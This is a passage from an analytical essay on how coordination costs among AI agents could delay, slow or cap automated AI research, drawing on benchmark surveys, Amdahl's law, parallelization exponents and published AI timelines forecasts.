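| Authority | Someone else has the right to decide | 27 (5%) |
| Timing | The work has to wait, follow a set order or meet a deadline | 34 (7%) |
| Incentives | Others want a different outcome, or the agent bears the consequences | 44 (8%) |
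| Changing conditions | The situation changes during the task | 45 (9%) |
| At least one of the six | | 118 (23%) |

Sixty percent of benchmark creators mentioned at least one of these conditions, but only 16 percent measured one separately. Even the 19 benchmarks with interdependent tasks provide little evidence about research organizations, because only two involve colleagues in an organization. The rest use a simulated customer, a human partner or other players in a game.

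The 23 percent figure is approximate because Claude read descriptions rather than the tasks themselves, so it could have missed features that the creators never described. When the researchers repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94 percent of the claims, which shows that Claude was consistent but not necessarily right. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which sells training and evaluation data to AI laboratories, so they may have an interest in demand for new benchmarks. Coverage is also improving. Creators claimed at least one of the features for only one of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023, but for 33 percent of those from 2026.

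Organizational conditions can greatly affect an agent's performance when a benchmark isolates them. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test that Barres helped create, success fell by 18 percent for GPT-4.1 and 25 percent for o4-mini when the agent had to guide a user through some of the steps instead of doing everything itself. Both models are old, and newer ones may lose less.

People who expect laboratories to rebuild themselves around AI agents have little reason to worry about the lack of tests with scattered facts or conflicting career interests, because those are largely features of human organizations. Interdependent tasks and the need for authority are harder to remove, and few benchmarks cover either.

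The taxonomy also has a gap for AI-native laboratories. Barres and colleagues do not count an agent's own sub-agents as separate actors, so they would classify a test as solitary work even if one agent directed a hundred copies of itself. They acknowledge that their theory comes from human organizations and that agents may not share all the human limits it assumes.

### Delay, slower growth or a ceiling

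Coordination could delay the speedup from automation while laboratories reorganize, slow the growth in the pace of research, or cap that pace. The table compares these effects in an invented example. The pace of research is 1 before automation, and without a coordination bottleneck, automation would double it every year. The delay lasts one year, the slower growth is 50 percent a year, and the cap is four times the original pace.

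| Year after automation | No coordination cost | One-year delay | Slower growth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 11.4 | 4 |

In the first four years, a laboratory with no coordination costs would make 30 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The other three would each make 12 to 15 years' worth, so their totals would be hard to tell apart. By the sixth year, the delayed laboratory would be working eight times as fast as the one at the ceiling. The ceiling has no effect in the first two years, so rapid early progress would not rule it out.

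If the main problem is that agents fit poorly into human organizations, the bottleneck is best modeled as a delay, and forecasters who work from agents' abilities only have to choose a later date. If shared infrastructure, verification and accountability still take most of the time and effort they take now, slower growth or a ceiling is more likely. The date of the first automated laboratory would then be a poor guide to how fast AI improves afterwards.

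### Faster agents and more agents

Amdahl's law shows how steps that agents cannot speed up can limit the overall speedup of research. Suppose agents do everything else 50 times as fast as people. If the steps they cannot speed up originally took 10 percent of the time, research speeds up by 1/(0.1 + 0.9/50), or about 8.5 times, and a one-year project takes 43 days. If those steps took 2 percent of the time, research speeds up about 25 times, and the same project takes about two weeks.

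However fast the agents, the speedup cannot exceed 10 with a serial share of 10 percent, or 50 with a share of 2 percent. Agents 500 times as fast as people would raise the first speedup only from 8.5 to 9.8, but would raise the second from 25 to about 46. How much of the serial share comes from human limits therefore matters a great deal. If four fifths of a laboratory's 10 percent share consisted of waiting for people to read proposals or come back from holiday, redesigning the laboratory for agents could reduce the share to about 2 percent. If most of it consisted of long training runs, the redesign would change little.

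These calculations apply to a fixed amount of research, but a laboratory with more agents could also pursue more ideas at once. The parallelization exponent λ describes how research output grows with the number of workers. A thousand times as many workers would produce about 16 times as much research if λ is 0.4, 126 times if it is 0.7, and 1,000 times if it is 1. These values of λ are illustrative, like the serial shares.

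Forecasters often borrow λ from studies of human researchers, but it may not apply to AI agents. The human figure includes losses from training newcomers and from hiring less able people once the best have jobs. Copies of an agent avoid both losses, which would raise λ, but they may also repeat one another's ideas more than people do, which would lower it. The human evidence also comes from much smaller changes in workforce size. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s, while automation could multiply the research workforce by a thousand in a short time.

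Past growth also reveals less about λ than it seems to. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of research, often written as

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. L is the amount of research labor, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If labor and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labor equals λ/β. Historical growth rates therefore give the ratio of the two exponents but not their separate values.

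Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio of the two exponents at roughly 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been tripling every year. That history is consistent with both exponents being 1 or both being 0.4. Suppose the workforce suddenly became 1,000 times as large and then stopped growing. A tenfold gain in efficiency, which takes about two years at the current rate, would take three days if both exponents were 1 and about eleven weeks if both were 0.4. The ratio alone therefore isn't enough to forecast how abrupt the change would be.

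### A limit on useful agents

The formula cannot hold at the scale of three days, because many single experiments take longer than that. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, makes this objection to the standard models in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In those models, any fixed λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

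He therefore caps useful research effort at the amount that a laboratory can divide, coordinate and recombine with its current methods, which he calls parallelization technology. Below the cap, all available effort is useful. Software for managing teams of agents would raise the cap, and so would a simulator accurate enough to replace some slow experiments.

Like Patel, Trammell thinks copies of an AI system may be much easier to coordinate than people, so the limit could jump once when AI systems take over from human researchers. But the number of agents could keep growing after the jump, and the outcome would then depend on how fast the limit continued to rise:

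- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, coordination makes no difference to the standard forecast.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that the agents are improving, progress still accelerates without end, but less quickly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

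Trammell does not estimate which case is most likely, and he says researchers have barely studied the question. He thinks laboratories have usually run short of researchers before running short of ways to use them, so we can learn little about the limit from historical data. Even if only a limited number of agents were useful, progress could continue if each agent became a better researcher or developers made the agents more varied.

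Unlike the coordination threshold of Imas and colleagues, Trammell's limit also depends on tools and on experiments that take time. A laboratory whose agents cooperate perfectly could still reach his limit if too many of them were waiting for the same result.

### How published forecasts treat coordination

The AI Futures Project publishes one of the most detailed forecasts of when an AI company will have an Automated Coder, meaning AI so useful that the company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected smaller speedups from AI before that point. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

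Those forecasts relied on METR's time horizons. In a later update in 2026, the AI Futures Project said this method has "huge weaknesses," including that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2. He assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly spring 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters chose the inputs to all of them and say they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

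Uplift reflects laboratory work more closely than a benchmark score does, because the engineers who report it work in real organizations. But they may be judging only how much faster they write code, not counting the time they wait for a reviewer or a share of the cluster. A reader of the update also objected that even a large speedup for human coders does not show that AI can do the work without them. Likewise, uplift in a laboratory where agents help people does not show how well a laboratory would work with agents as its main workforce.

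The AI Futures Project's model discounts labor added in parallel, which slows growth. The 2026 update also accounts for the time a laboratory needs to retrain a model before benefiting from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, also allows for serial steps the model may have missed. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

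None of the forecasts includes a stated adjustment for the time laboratories need to reorganize around agents. They also assume that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes government-imposed delays and probably most voluntary safety pauses. The forecasts are therefore better estimates of when the technology could be ready than of when a real laboratory would finish the work.

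Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, speeding up without any increase in staff or computing power. Their condition is

(return to research) × (research productivity gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the λ/β ratio, about 1. The last term is about 6.5 when Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For AI progress to be self-sustaining, each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even the fourfold productivity gain that its staff reported would be only about 9 percent per point. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so, since the gain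 per point seems to be rising.

They list labor, data and several uses of computing power as possible bottlenecks, but include no separate term for coordination. They estimate the return to research from past growth, so the estimate already reflects past coordination losses. But a forecast that keeps the return at 1 assumes that these losses will not change much when agents replace people, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true.

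The assumption could decide the result. Suppose agents multiply so quickly that research effort grows tenfold a year, but they duplicate so much work that algorithmic efficiency still only triples. The return would fall to ln 3/ln 10, or about 0.48, and each point on the index would have to raise productivity by 32 percent. If agents instead coordinated so well that the return rose to 1.8, the required gain would fall to slightly below 9 percent. On the fourfold figure, AI progress would already be on the edge of self-sustaining acceleration.

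A return of 1.8 is near the top of the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite for three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half if the return stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. They mention that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or struggle to divide the most valuable research, but only as one cause of diminishing returns. They treat long training runs, which can take three months or more, as a separate obstacle and say there is no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow progress.

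Other forecasts leave out researchers. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments, which they consider plausible if chips limit research more than labor does. Their λ describes the benefit of adding chips, not workers. If they are right, better coordination would help mainly by improving a laboratory's choice of experiments, and forecasts should depend more on the supply of chips than on how laboratories organize their agents.

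Forecasts based on judgment are harder to separate into their assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR survey on effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasters may have considered coordination, but we can't tell from their probabilities how much weight they gave it. Clark's prediction is also about whether a system could build its successor, not how fast.

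OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher is a target, not a forecast. Meeting it would show that an AI system could choose and pursue research questions, but not that thousands of copies could work on the same frontier model without interfering with one another's work.

### Observations that would separate the views

The most direct evidence would be how much progress a whole laboratory makes per unit of computing power as it adds agents. The laboratory would divide the number of improvements that held up in larger runs by all the computing power it used for research, including what the agents consumed. If this ratio held steady or rose while agents used a growing share of the computing power, coordination would not be much of a constraint. A falling ratio would be harder to interpret, because ideas also get harder to find over time.

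Trammell suggests an experiment to separate these two explanations. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. Every group would start with the same easy ideas available. If 100 agents achieved four times as much as ten did, λ would be about 0.6 over that range. If 1,000 agents achieved hardly more than 100 agents did, the groups would have reached a ceiling.

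Researchers could repeat the experiment with better tools and better-trained agents to see whether the ceiling moved, much like the test that Imas and colleagues propose. The results might overstate the agents' abilities, though, because the experiment has a single measure of success, which makes it unusually easy to decide which changes to keep.

Frontier laboratories could run a more realistic test by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power for experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper if agents supplied the additional labor. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected much less than twice the progress from doubling both, duplicated work and coordination would be likely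 reasons. However, their answers would reflect human teams and might not apply to agents.

Researchers could find out how much friction is specific to human organizations by keeping the technical task the same and changing its surroundings, as Barres and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. For example, one group of agents could combine ten changes to a training recipe in a laboratory with scattered documents and unclear authority, while another group combined the same changes with complete records and explicit rules about who decides. If the second group did almost as well as a single agent given ten times as long, most of the first group's shortfall would have come from how people had organized its laboratory.

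Comparing new laboratories built around agents with established ones would provide evidence outside the experiments. If old procedures are the main obstacle, any lead the new laboratories have in progress per chip should shrink as established ones reorganize. If dependence between tasks is the main obstacle, the new laboratories should lose that lead as they add projects that share a cluster and contribute to one model.

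Outsiders cannot yet make most of these comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets laboratories spend on running agents. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and agents, and how quickly their algorithms improve. With several years of such figures, forecasters could start to estimate whether 100 times as many agents produced about 6 times as much research (a λ of 0.4) or about 25 times as much (a λ of 0.7).
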